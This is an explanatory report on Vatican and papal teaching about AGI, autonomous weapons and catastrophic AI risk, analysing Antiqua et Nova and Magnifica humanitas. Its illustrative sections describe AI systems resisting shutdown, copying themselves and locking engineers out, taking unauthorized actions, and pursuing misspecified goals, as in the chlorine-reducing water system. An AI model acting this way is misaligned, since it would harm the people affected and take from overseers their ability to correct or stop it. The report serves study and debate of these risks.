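# Papal and Vatican teaching on AGI, superintelligence and catastrophic AI risk

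## The texts, their authority and the meaning of AGI and catastrophic risk

Papal and Vatican teaching on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of letters, notes, messages and speeches, most of them written since the end of 2023. Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI, and he spoke about it to the G7 leaders that June. In January 2025 two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, published a long doctrinal note, *Antiqua et Nova*. Francis died that April. His successor, Leo XIV, made AI the theme of his first encyclical (a papal teaching letter), *Magnifica humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

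The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* (2026) recounts that when Leo XIV became pope, he took his name from Leo XIII because he thought the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and the rise of AI. Leo XIII's 1891 letter *Rerum novarum* had applied Catholic teaching to the first great industrial revolution. Most of what Leo XIV and Francis have taught about AI concerns jobs, schools, truth in public life, surveillance and war. This report covers the smaller part that concerns machines that might surpass human abilities, escape human control or help to destroy humanity.

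### The terms

*Antiqua et Nova* starts from narrow AI, meaning systems that handle a limited task such as translating a text or classifying images. This category was already a poor fit in 2025, because the note counts answering questions as a narrow function, and a chatbot that answers questions on any topic is hardly limited to one task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, while superintelligence would surpass human intellectual capacities. Near its end, the note defines AGI more loosely as AI that would "match or surpass" human intelligence, which blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. The distinction is worth keeping because a machine that equals people raises different fears from one that surpasses them.

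All these definitions describe functional intelligence, which is measured by the tasks a system carries out, regardless of what, if anything, happens inside it.

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm to whole populations. An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of some permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an inescapable tyranny. The note again uses terms more loosely than most specialists do. It reports that some AI researchers worry about an "existential risk" to the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself", whereas most specialists would call the ruin of a region catastrophic and only the threat to humanity existential.

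Two routes to disaster, misuse and loss of control, matter most for what follows. Misuse is when people do harm on purpose with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a terrorist cell might ask a system how to make a virus more contagious, and the system might tell them. Loss of control is when an AI system causes an outcome that nobody wanted and nobody can stop any more. This could happen if a company sets a system to run its computer networks, notices that it is pursuing the wrong goal, and tries to switch it off, but finds that it has copied itself to computers elsewhere and locked the engineers out.

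Laws against terrorism, checks on customers and clear rules about accountability help against misuse. They help much less against loss of control, because careful and decent people can cause it. Alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions, would help prevent loss of control, as would deciding not to build the system.

Weapons can be misused, as when a general sends drones to massacre civilians, or get out of control, as when a swarm of drones keeps attacking after its commanders have called it off. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes Leo's warning in the encyclical about weapons systems "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". He could mean either that governments fail to regulate them or that operators cannot stop them.

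The Vatican texts also have their own vocabulary. The technocratic paradigm is Francis's name for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Posthumanists expect such changes to go so far that the result may no longer be fully human. Idolatry, in the Bible, is the worship of something humans have made, and *Antiqua et Nova* applies the word to people who put AI in the place of God.

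### AI in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the dispute over these dangers had reached heads of state. President Trump had called the safety concerns a "hoax", while several figures in the AI industry had warned that safety measures might not be keeping pace with increasingly powerful systems, according to OK!'s *Pope Leo Says AI Fears Aren't 'Fake News'* (2026). People who know the technology well talk of catastrophe partly because even those who create AI systems do not fully understand them, a point that The Pillar finds in the encyclical. The systems also act with some independence. In January 2025 *Antiqua et Nova* described AI as designed to make certain choices autonomously and to reach solutions that its programmers had not foreseen. Developers are also racing one another, and Leo complained to reporters in September 2026 about a debate over "power" and "who gets there first". That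 race leaves little time to find a dangerous fault in systems that are only partly understood and act for themselves. On 30 October Leo told a group of AI researchers at the Vatican that they shared a certain unease. He said they knew which way to go but not enough was yet happening to get there, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*.

### Who speaks for the Church, and how much it binds

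Catholics call the teaching authority of the pope and the bishops the Magisterium. It covers faith and morals, including the part of morality that people can work out by reason without revelation. Its teachings carry different levels of authority, and the usual guide to those levels is *Donum veritatis*, an instruction on the work of theologians that the Vatican (1990) issued through its doctrinal office.

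The instruction distinguishes three levels of teaching, each calling for a different response from Catholics. When the Magisterium infallibly declares that God has revealed something, Catholics owe it the assent of faith. When the Magisterium definitively teaches a truth that is not part of revelation but is strictly and intimately connected with it, they must firmly accept and hold it. When it teaches without intending to act definitively, they owe "religious submission of will and intellect". No pope has issued an infallible or definitive pronouncement about AI. The texts on AI repeat older doctrines that have higher authority, such as the doctrine that God made human beings in his image, but what they add about machines has at most the authority of the third level.

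The Vatican's instruction uses "submission" in a strong sense that requires more than outward compliance. A theologian who has serious difficulties with a teaching should keep studying it and raise the problem with church authorities, not in the mass media. He may not reject the teaching merely because the opposite seems more probable to him. The instruction also rejects the idea that only infallible teaching is binding.

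Teachings on that third rung vary a good deal in weight. The Second Vatican Council offered guidance on the pope's non-infallible teaching in *Lumen Gentium* (1964), its constitution on the Church, telling Catholics to gauge his mind from the character of the documents, how often he repeats a doctrine and his manner of speaking. The Crossroads Initiative's *Pope Leo XIV* reprints the passage.

JURIST ranks an encyclical among the most significant teaching documents a pope can issue. A doctrinal note ranks lower because the pope does not write it in his own name. Under a Vatican instruction, however, texts of the doctrinal office that the pope expressly approves share in his ordinary teaching authority. The closing lines of the note, *Antiqua et Nova*, record that Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. A commentary that shares the encyclical's title, *Magnifica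 Humanitas*, calls the step from the note to the encyclical a "leap" in authority. That is fair up to a point, since the encyclical asks for assent with more force, but both texts ask for the same kind of assent.

Addresses rank lower still. Popes give a great many of them, some no more than greetings, and by the council's test a single speech carries little authority unless it takes up what weightier texts already teach. A remark to journalists is not made in a document. On 28 September 2026, on his way back from France, Leo told reporters that he did not think the warnings of AI specialists were "fake news". The source for the exchange is OK!, a celebrity magazine. The remark is good evidence of what he thinks, but Catholics have no duty to agree with it.

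### Moral principles and technical facts

A document's rank only partly settles how much authority its statements carry, because one document can contain very different kinds of statement. The Vatican's instruction says the Magisterium sometimes intervenes in open questions that involve "certain contingent and conjectural elements" as well as solid principles, and that the two can often be told apart only with time. It also says that some documents making practical judgments "might not be free from all deficiencies", because bishops and their advisers have not always grasped the full complexity of a question.

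A Catholic may learn from revelation and the moral law that nobody may kill the innocent, but not how fast machines will improve or whether engineers will be able to switch them off. A pope depends on the same experts as everyone else on these technical questions, and his judgment can be no better than their information. Leo seems well aware of this. The Pillar notes his remark that any discussion of what AI is like can quickly go out of date.

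*Antiqua et Nova* makes several kinds of claim, and they do not all bind Catholics equally. It quotes Francis's moral norm that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It also says that only a human person can be morally responsible, which is a claim about human nature and close to settled doctrine. Its warning that it is a small step from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction is a technical forecast. Finally, it ranks misuse by malicious people as a more pressing concern than AI's theoretical risks, which rests on an estimate of what machines can do and how soon. Of these four claims, the ranking bears most directly on loss of control, but it is among those that bind least. An engineer with better evidence could dispute it and remain a Catholic in good standing.

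Catholic writers disagree more about how people abuse this distinction than about the distinction itself. In *A Lost Opportunity*, a review of the Vatican's handbook of social teaching, Gregg objects that the handbook mixes quotations from texts of unequal authority, and that readers often give great importance to "contingent historically conditioned judgments". Word on Fire, a Catholic media ministry, points out that non-definitive teaching can contain errors of argument, prudence or even content, and that a competent theologian may note them without denying the Church's authority.

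The opposite abuse, which is at least as tempting, is to dismiss an unwelcome papal warning about AI by calling it prudential. The Vatican's instruction also rules this out by denying that single mistakes entitle anyone to conclude that the Magisterium is habitually wrong in its practical judgments. A papal warning of extinction would therefore give a Catholic a serious reason to look into the danger, though it would not make the danger any more likely.

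### The record from 2023 to 2026

Leo's speeches matter for the council's second sign of weight, which is repetition. He presented the encyclical in person, and the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports that he called AI an "epochal turning point". The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* covered his July call for international dialogue, which used the same phrase. In August he spoke about AI to a meeting of Catholic legislators, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. A conference in Rome in September was the occasion for The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pope Leo at UNESCO*, described his speech that month at UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education,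 science and culture.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which is the Vatican's think tank on bioethics, hosted the October meeting with researchers together with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI safety. The Associated Press article *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* summarizes Leo's speech there. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter friendly to the pope, quotes it at more length.

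| Date | Text or occasion | Form and rank | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Francis, message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024 | Papal message | Asks for a binding international treaty on AI |
| 24 January 2024 | Francis, message for the World Day of Social Communications | Papal message | Calls for "wisdom of heart" in the face of AI |
| 14 June 2024 | Francis to the G7 leaders, Borgo Egnazia, Italy | Papal address | No machine should choose to take a human life |
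| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Doctrinal note with papal approval | Compares human and artificial intelligence; mentions existential risk |
| May 2025 | Leo XIV, soon after his election | Papal address | Gives AI as part of the reason for his name |
| November 2025 | Leo to Catholic technologists at a Vatican forum | Papal message | Innovation can share in God's act of creation (Letters from Leo) |
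| February 2026 | *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, by the International Theological Commission | Study by an advisory body, below papal teaching | Criticises transhumanism and posthumanism (The Pillar) |
| 15 May 2026, released 25 May | *Magnifica humanitas* | Encyclical, the weightiest text here | Applies Catholic social teaching to AI in education, politics, work and war |
| 25 May 2026 | Leo, presenting the encyclical | Papal address | AI "needs to be disarmed" (Letters from Leo) |
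| August 2026 | Leo to Catholic legislators | Papal address | Algorithms create a new form of domination (Gioino) |
| September 2026 | Leo to an international conference in Rome | Papal address or message | Innovation must serve human dignity and the common good (The Catholic Herald) |
| September 2026 | Leo at UNESCO | Papal address | AI can correlate data but cannot answer what life means (Stanciuc) |
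| 28 September 2026 | Leo to journalists, returning from France | Spoken remark | Fears about AI are not "fake news" (OK!) |
| 30 October 2026 | Leo to AI researchers at the Vatican | Papal address | The most urgent need is for institutions that put known principles into practice (Associated Press) |

### The question

Quotations from the popes and their offices can support the view that they take human extinction and loss of control seriously, that they dismiss these risks, or that they take some other position. *Antiqua et Nova* grants that the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph it calls misuse the "more immediate and pressing concern". Leo told the journalists in September that closing our eyes to the danger was probably not responsible. A month later, speaking to an audience that an AI safety group had helped bring together, he called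 the lack of institutions the most urgent problem.

The subject of each warning matters more than which line is the most alarming or the most soothing. The only passage in the note that uses the term "existential risk" is in a section on warfare, and its argument starts from a weapon.

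## How Antiqua et Nova connects AI weapons to human extinction

The warning about existential risk appears in paragraphs 99 to 103 of *Antiqua et Nova*, a passage that the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education based mostly on earlier teaching on war. The passage's footnotes cite popes, the Second Vatican Council and the Catechism, but no technical work on AI.

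### The steps of the argument

The argument starts with Francis's observation that remote control weakens people's sense of the devastation they cause and of their responsibility for it. According to paragraph 99, autonomous weapons add to the problem by making war "more viable". Catholic teaching allows war only in legitimate self-defence and as a last resort, but a government that can attack without losing any soldiers may go to war before it has exhausted the alternatives. The paragraph ends with a warning about an arms race and about the instruments of war growing "well beyond the scope of human oversight".

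The secular paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that an aggressive country will face less scrutiny at home if it puts none of its own soldiers in danger. Leo XIV kept the argument in his encyclical, warning that AI makes war look more efficient and easier to sustain politically, according to Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare*.

Paragraph 100 raises a different objection to lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It objects to the weapons themselves because machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment, so even a weapon that never missed would be unacceptable. Francis had asked for a ban on using such weapons and a reconsideration of their development. A footnote cites the Holy See's statement to a UN disarmament commission in April 2024 that autonomous weapons can never be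 morally responsible subjects.

Such weapons already exist. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without a human operator. They also cite a UN report suggesting that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya by itself. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says only that such an attack "may" have happened, while *The Machines Must Not Choose Who Dies* (2026), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats it as having already happened once.

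Paragraph 101 links autonomous killing to human extinction. The two Vatican departments themselves assert that it is "a small step" from precise autonomous killing to large-scale destruction. They attribute the fear of an existential risk to "some AI researchers", whom no footnote identifies, but say themselves that the danger "demands serious attention". So they tell Catholics to take the danger seriously without giving any opinion on how likely it is. Diocesi di Cremona's *Antiqua et nova, nota della Santa Sede sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a summary for Italian Catholics, however, presents the existential risk as the Holy See's own view.

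Antiqua et Nova also draws on teaching about war to explain why the danger should be taken seriously. It recalls a long-standing concern about technologies that give war uncontrollable destructive power, and quotes the council's call for "an entirely new attitude", which was made about total war. Francis had already written more generally in his peace message (Vatican, 2023) that some of the possibilities technology gives people may put human survival at risk.

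None of this describes a machine that pursues a goal nobody meant it to have. The English wording could include one, since it mentions technology with "the potential to act" in threatening ways, but the sentences before and after it are about weapons. Other paragraphs of the note could support an argument about loss of control, though the departments never connect them with the sentence about extinction. Paragraph 3 mentions solutions that programmers did not foresee. Paragraph 45 states that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans assign to them, but concedes that people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish" as the systems learn more independently. Paragraph 104, leading up to a criticism of idolatry, observes that humanity is in some cases ceding control of the world's resources to machines.

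Many researchers who worry about extinction start from those remarks. According to Maas and colleagues, debates in their field have mostly concerned advanced non-military systems, which might do enormous harm if people fail to control them or align them with human values. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that scholars of military ethics concentrate on physical weapons and dehumanisation and pay too little attention to loss of control. *Antiqua et Nova* takes its warning about extinction from the extinction researchers but bases it on the ethics of weapons.

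### How small the step is

The software that guides one accurate drone can guide a hundred thousand, so carrying out a massacre is mostly a matter of having enough drones. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* finds a strong case for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Money would not be much of an obstacle either, judging by an estimate from Anthony Aguirre that Maas and colleagues discuss. If a drone costs $100 and half of all drones hit their targets, an attack with 100,000 casualties takes 200,000 drones and $20 million. Doubling that to pay for delivery brings the total to $40 million, compared with $33.5 million for a single Minuteman III nuclear missile without its warheads.

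In the same chapter, the three authors nevertheless doubt that swarms could cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within minutes to several years. Tiny drones cannot fly far or carry much, and armies were not buying enough of the larger ones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at about 2,000 over the following decade. That forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, so it is a poor guide to what states would buy now. The authors also admit that a government expecting a major war could step up production, and that the US Navy was discussing swarms of up to a million drones as early as 2020.

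Turchin, one of the cited researchers, thinks drone swarms are unlikely ever to become an existential risk, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a very large war. In paragraph 101, the step from AI weapons to destruction on the scale of Hiroshima is fairly small, but the step to human extinction is enormous, and the note gives no argument for it beyond the worries of unnamed researchers.

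AI weapons could come much closer to causing human extinction where nuclear weapons are involved. Maas and colleagues see significantly more potential for global catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear forces than in autonomous weapons alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Autonomous weapons might destroy a country's command posts and nuclear arsenal so quickly that it could not retaliate, and every nuclear power would have to allow for that possibility. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first. Yet paragraphs 99 to 103 of *Antiqua et Nova* never mention nuclear weapons by name.

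### Misuse and theoretical risk

After asking for serious attention, the departments add in paragraph 102 that misuse by malicious individuals is "the more immediate and pressing concern". The Italian text, which the Vatican's bulletin prints first, is milder and says only that there are also more urgent and immediate dangers ("ci sono anche pericoli più urgenti e immediati"). The bulletin labels the English a translation. The English puts misuse ahead of AI's theoretical risks, while the Italian only adds other dangers to them. Neither version describes misuse as worse than those risks.

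The ranking depends partly on the word "theoretical", which is ambiguous. A theoretical risk could be one that has never happened, one known only from models and arguments, or one that probably never will happen. A world war fought with hydrogen bombs is theoretical in the first two senses, but that reassures few people. The departments give no evidence that the risk is theoretical in the third sense.

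A danger can also be "pressing" without being "immediate", because even a distant danger calls for action now if the remedy is slow. Maas and colleagues note that governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014. More than ten years later, the Vatican was still asking for a ban. Agreement on machines that nobody has built yet may be even harder to reach, because they are harder to picture than weapons, so work on it needs to start early.

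The more urgent risk is not necessarily the more important one. A hospital may treat a bleeding hand before a tumour, even though the tumour is more serious. The usual argument for precaution against extinction is that nobody would be left to change the law afterwards, as survivors of a terrorist attack can.

Paragraph 102 gives two reasons for putting misuse first. AI, like any tool, extends human power, and history shows that people abuse power. The first reason echoes Francis's speech to the G7 (Vatican, 2024), in which he called AI above all a tool, whose benefits and harms will depend on how people use it. The second is a strong reason to fear misuse but a much weaker reason to worry less about other risks. The same sentence of the paragraph calls AI's future capabilities "unpredictable", and people who cannot predict what AI will be able to do cannot be very sure that malicious use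 is the bigger worry.

The focus on malicious individuals also fits badly with a warning about human survival. The footnote to the ranking quotes Francis on sophisticated weapons that end up in the wrong hands and help terrorists. Maas and colleagues considered terrorist swarms and thought it unlikely that any such group could scale up its attacks to a global catastrophe, or prepare attacks of that size undetected. States have far greater means, and they can also blunder into a nuclear war that none of their leaders wants. The ranking of "theoretical risks" against "individuals with malicious intentions" leaves out this possibility.

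Misuse and loss of control can occur in the same event. A militia might send a swarm of drones to kill the police in a border town. The targeting software might also class ambulance crews as police, and keep directing attacks after the militia's leaders have accepted a ceasefire and tried to recall the drones. Killing the police would be misuse, and the later deaths would be a loss of control, since even the militia did not want them. The release of the swarm would have caused both, so it makes little sense to ask which danger was more pressing. Keeping drones away from militias would have prevented this attack, but a regular army could lose control of the same software. A reliable way to recall the drones would have helped in either case.

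### A machine with authority to launch

A government with nuclear weapons might fear a surprise attack that would kill its leaders before they could respond. To guard against this, it could let a computer system launch missiles if sensors report incoming warheads and the leaders do not answer within ten minutes. States have discussed such "dead hand" arrangements since the 1980s, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents*.

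Paragraph 100 rules this out. Francis's rule that no machine should choose to take a human life covers the system, because the machine would determine whether the people in the target cities die. The rule applies even if, as a defender might argue, the system is not an autonomous weapon in the note's sense because officers chose the cities years ago and the machine identifies no targets. The argument doesn't need the "small step" to weapons of mass destruction, since the missiles already are such weapons.

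If a storm cut off the leaders' telephones and the sensors mistook a scientific rocket for an attack that same night, the system would launch. Paragraph 102 would place this disaster among the theoretical risks, because the government only wanted to deter a war and nobody had malicious intentions. Other parts of the note handle the case better. Paragraph 44 leaves ultimate responsibility with human decision-makers, and paragraph 46 holds the users of AI responsible for "the power they have delegated". The officials who set up the system would therefore answer for a war they never meant to start. This moral reasoning is sound, but holding the officials responsible would not undo the launch.

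A system that learns could fail in a stranger way. If its designers trained it to keep the country able to retaliate at all times, it might classify engineers disconnecting it for repairs as an enemy attack on the command network, and launch. The note doesn't describe this kind of loss of control, which AI safety researchers fear, but the ban in paragraph 100 would still prevent it by forbidding anyone to hand over the authority to launch. This is a strength of the weapons argument, because a rule against delegation works even if nobody foresees how the machine will fail.

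The rule is weaker when a person keeps the final decision in name only. For example, an officer might have four minutes to accept or refuse a system's recommendation to launch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports studies in which military AI systems consistently recommended more aggressive action than human strategists, including nuclear escalation in simulated conflicts. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could increase the risk of unintended escalation. It also says that well-used automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide, so banning every computer in the chain of command might do harm. Paragraph 100 calls for "proper human control" but does not specify how much control the officer must have. Leo's encyclical goes a little further, requiring control that is "effective, self-aware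 and responsible", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

The note is harder to apply when nobody gives the AI system a weapon. A system that runs a company's computer networks might break into a military one because doing so served its goal. The safeguard in paragraph 100 applies when people hand a machine authority over lethal choices, so it doesn't cover a machine that gains access to weapons without anyone's permission. A Catholic who wanted to guard against that would have to start from paragraph 45, which addresses shrinking control, and work out the rest without the note's help.

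### What the note asks for

Antiqua et Nova's firmest demand is that governments reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and prohibit their use, starting with the introduction of more human control. Paragraph 103 more broadly calls for a clear stand against all applications of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity". It also says AI in armaments should receive "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny", which implies that some military AI could pass.

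The passage does not make clear which applications threaten life "inherently" and which do so only when misused. An early-warning system that recommends a launch could fall into either category. The passage also does not specify who should carry out the scrutiny or how one country could verify another's compliance. The departments cite Francis's peace message three times in their footnotes to these paragraphs but omit its call for a binding treaty on AI. Alexander Filipović, who teaches social ethics at the University of Vienna, criticised the note in a 2025 commentary for not addressing the global regulation of AI, even in its section on warfare.

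The request for "serious attention" to human survival is vaguer still. The departments do not ask anyone to study the danger, test systems for it or refrain from building a machine that might cause it. Their general advice on unpredictable effects, in paragraph 110, is to respond appropriately at every level of society as the effects of AI "become clearer". This is sensible for a chatbot in a school, where teachers can see the harm and change the rules the following term, but the government with the launch system might not find out how it fails until it is too late to respond.

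## The claim that machine intelligence is only functional, and loss of control

*Antiqua et Nova*, the note from the Vatican's doctrine and culture departments, claims near its beginning that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and warns about extinction near its end. The first claim does not imply that AI could never outwit the people who built it, and the dicasteries never draw that conclusion. But the word "intelligence" makes that inference tempting, so readers could easily take the claim as a reason to worry less.

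### Two meanings of intelligence

The departments start from how computer scientists have defined their subject. When John McCarthy organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI research, he described its problem as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent in a human. Alan Turing had proposed a similar standard in 1950, under which a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The departments call this focus on results reductive because it ignores how a machine arrives at its answers and covers only specific intellectual tasks, leaving out emotions, creativity and people's moral and religious sense.

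*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person. It takes from Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, a distinction between two modes of one intelligence: *intellectus*, the inward grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. It also follows the older Christian view that body and soul form a single nature, so people normally come to know things through their bodies. A nurse who sees that a patient is frightened uses her eyes and her medical training, but she also knows fear from having been afraid. Paragraph 31 contrasts that kind of growth with machine learning, in which a system without a body processes vast collections of recorded human experience.

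The departments conclude in paragraph 12 that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". In a footnote they soften this slightly, saying that anyone who speaks of machines thinking should specify that this means calculation and not critical thought, since human thought "eludes programming". In footnote 10 they extend the claim to future AGI. Even if it "were to appear truly intelligent", they write, "it would still remain functional in nature."

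Footnote 10 matters most for loss of control. In it, the departments grant that a machine might one day appear truly intelligent, but deny that this would change what the machine is. No test result could refute this view, since passing a test would only be another appearance of intelligence. Because the view is compatible with any level of performance, it gives no basis for predicting how well a machine will perform, and it cannot show that AGI is far off or that an AGI would be weak.

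Paragraphs 30 to 32 come closer to a forecast. The departments write that AI works only within "a logical-mathematical framework, which imposes inherent limitations", and that its computing abilities amount to a fraction of what the human mind can do. Their examples of what AI lacks are moral discernment and authentic relationships, and they say only that it cannot "currently" replicate these. Such limits would be reassuring only if they also kept machines poor at planning, and breaking into a power station's computers, for example, does not require moral discernment. The departments also do not seem to expect machines to stay weak. They write elsewhere that AI's speed and skill often rival or surpass those of people, and in paragraph 33 they call its capacities "seemingly limitless".

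### Cultivated more than built

Leo XIV takes up the same claim in paragraphs 97 to 99 of *Magnifica humanitas* and adds that everyone, including the designers, has only a limited understanding of how AI systems work. He describes current systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework within which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. John-Clark Levin quotes the passage in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, a commentary published the day the encyclical was released, and calls it the most essential fact for anyone to understand about today's AI.

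The developers of a chatbot choose its training material and a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a huge quantity of numbers inside the system to improve its answers. They can test what the resulting system does, but they mostly cannot tell from the numbers why it does it, whereas an engineer who builds a bridge can explain what each beam is for.

Levin goes further than Leo and traces the vast majority of AI risk to this way of making systems, because training produces models with "goals and capabilities that the developers did not intend". Leo mentions the ignorance but not the unintended goals, and his discussion of alignment later in the encyclical is mainly about who chooses the values.

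Still, his paragraph fits badly with two statements in the earlier note. The departments held that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them. If developers do not design every detail of a system, they may not have designed its goals either, and the system may develop a different goal from the one they intended. The departments also distinguished human thought from AI because human thought cannot be programmed. But nobody programs a cultivated system in the ordinary sense, so this no longer distinguishes people from machines very well. Machines may still lack an inner life, but the argument from the body supports that better than the argument from programming.

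In paragraph 99 Leo writes, in the present tense, that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He says they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and "do not understand what they produce". Levin agrees that machines lack experiences, at least with current technology, and is glad that Leo did not rule out experience in future machines, a question Levin thinks needs more research. Levin may be reading too much into Leo's silence about future machines. Leo did not withdraw footnote 10 of the doctrinal note, which explicitly covers a future AGI, and a Catholic could easily accept both texts. But a single footnote is a weak basis for treating the question as closed.

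### Understanding, capability and goals

People who argue about dangerous machines use "intelligence" for at least three things. One is understanding, meaning whether a system has an inner life in which it experiences anything or grasps what its own words mean. Another is capability, meaning how well it predicts, plans and gets results. A third is its goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour reliably tends towards, whether or not its makers intended them. Footnote 10 and paragraph 99 are about understanding, whereas loss of control depends on capability and goals.

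Suppose a water company puts an AI system in charge of its treatment works and trains it to minimise customer complaints. Many customers dislike the taste of chlorine, and complaints fall whenever the system adds less of it. The system keeps reducing the dose, and after some weeks people in the town fall ill. In Leo's sense, it never understood what illness is, because it has no body and has never been sick. It was still good at reducing complaints. People fell ill because the company wanted healthy customers but had trained the system to pursue something else. An inspector who checked only whether the system really understood water would not have found out whether the water was safe to drink.

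Existing systems can also be capable without understanding. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions AlphaGo, the program that became a world champion at the board game Go. Hardly anyone supposes that AlphaGo enjoys Go or knows what a game is. Russell also describes social-media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's preferences, which he thinks did disastrous damage to democracy. The algorithms needed no inner life to do this, and nobody had asked for the damage. Nor does having an inner life make someone dangerous, since a two-year-old feels joy and pain but lacks the ability to take control of anything important.

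A Catholic can therefore deny that machines understand anything and still have to find out what they can do and what goals they pursue. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* mentions several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems took unauthorized actions. To prevent more of them, engineers need to know the systems' capabilities and goals, whether or not the systems feel anything.

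### Competence without consciousness

AI safety researchers have long argued that the danger comes from competence. In Russell's version of the argument, people usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective. They cannot specify everything they care about, and a machine that is good at reaching its objective may sacrifice whatever they leave out, which in the water company's case was health. A small system with an incomplete objective does limited harm before somebody notices. Russell worries about a system with the same flaw that has superhuman abilities and operates all over the world.

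Russell argues that people could not switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would already have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it. It could do this without fearing death, as long as it could work out that being switched off would make it fail at its objective. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, had argued that machines have no reason to develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody has to, because staying switched on helps with almost any objective. A more capable version of the water system might route its controls around the main switch simply because complaints would rise while the system was off.

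The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals from being changed. He warns against calling these intermediate goals "drives", because the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so.

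Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom sees no need to disagree, because the man could still be superb at planning. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

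The departments attribute to machines roughly what Bostrom calls intelligence. They deny machines the orientation towards the true and the good that belongs to human intelligence in its full sense, and the ability to hear the voice of conscience, which might have kept that intelligence in check. This removes one popular reason for hope, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is right and then do it, because on the Catholic view there is no one inside the machine for moral truth to move. Anyone who accepts footnote 10 therefore has, if anything, more reason than a secular optimist to ask what a very capable machine would pursue.

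The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people depends on general intelligence, while the claim that such a machine could have any goal depends on merely instrumental intelligence. A generally intelligent being could reflect on its final goals and perhaps drop a silly one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, notes that enough instrumental intelligence is what a machine needs to reach its goal, since the term means being good at reaching goals.

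A Catholic cannot easily find reassurance in Müller and Cannon's argument, because footnote 10 classes all machine intelligence as functional. A machine might still compute the steps of moral reflection and act on the result, much as a chatbot can produce kind words without kindness. Whether it would do so depends on its training, and theology cannot settle that question.

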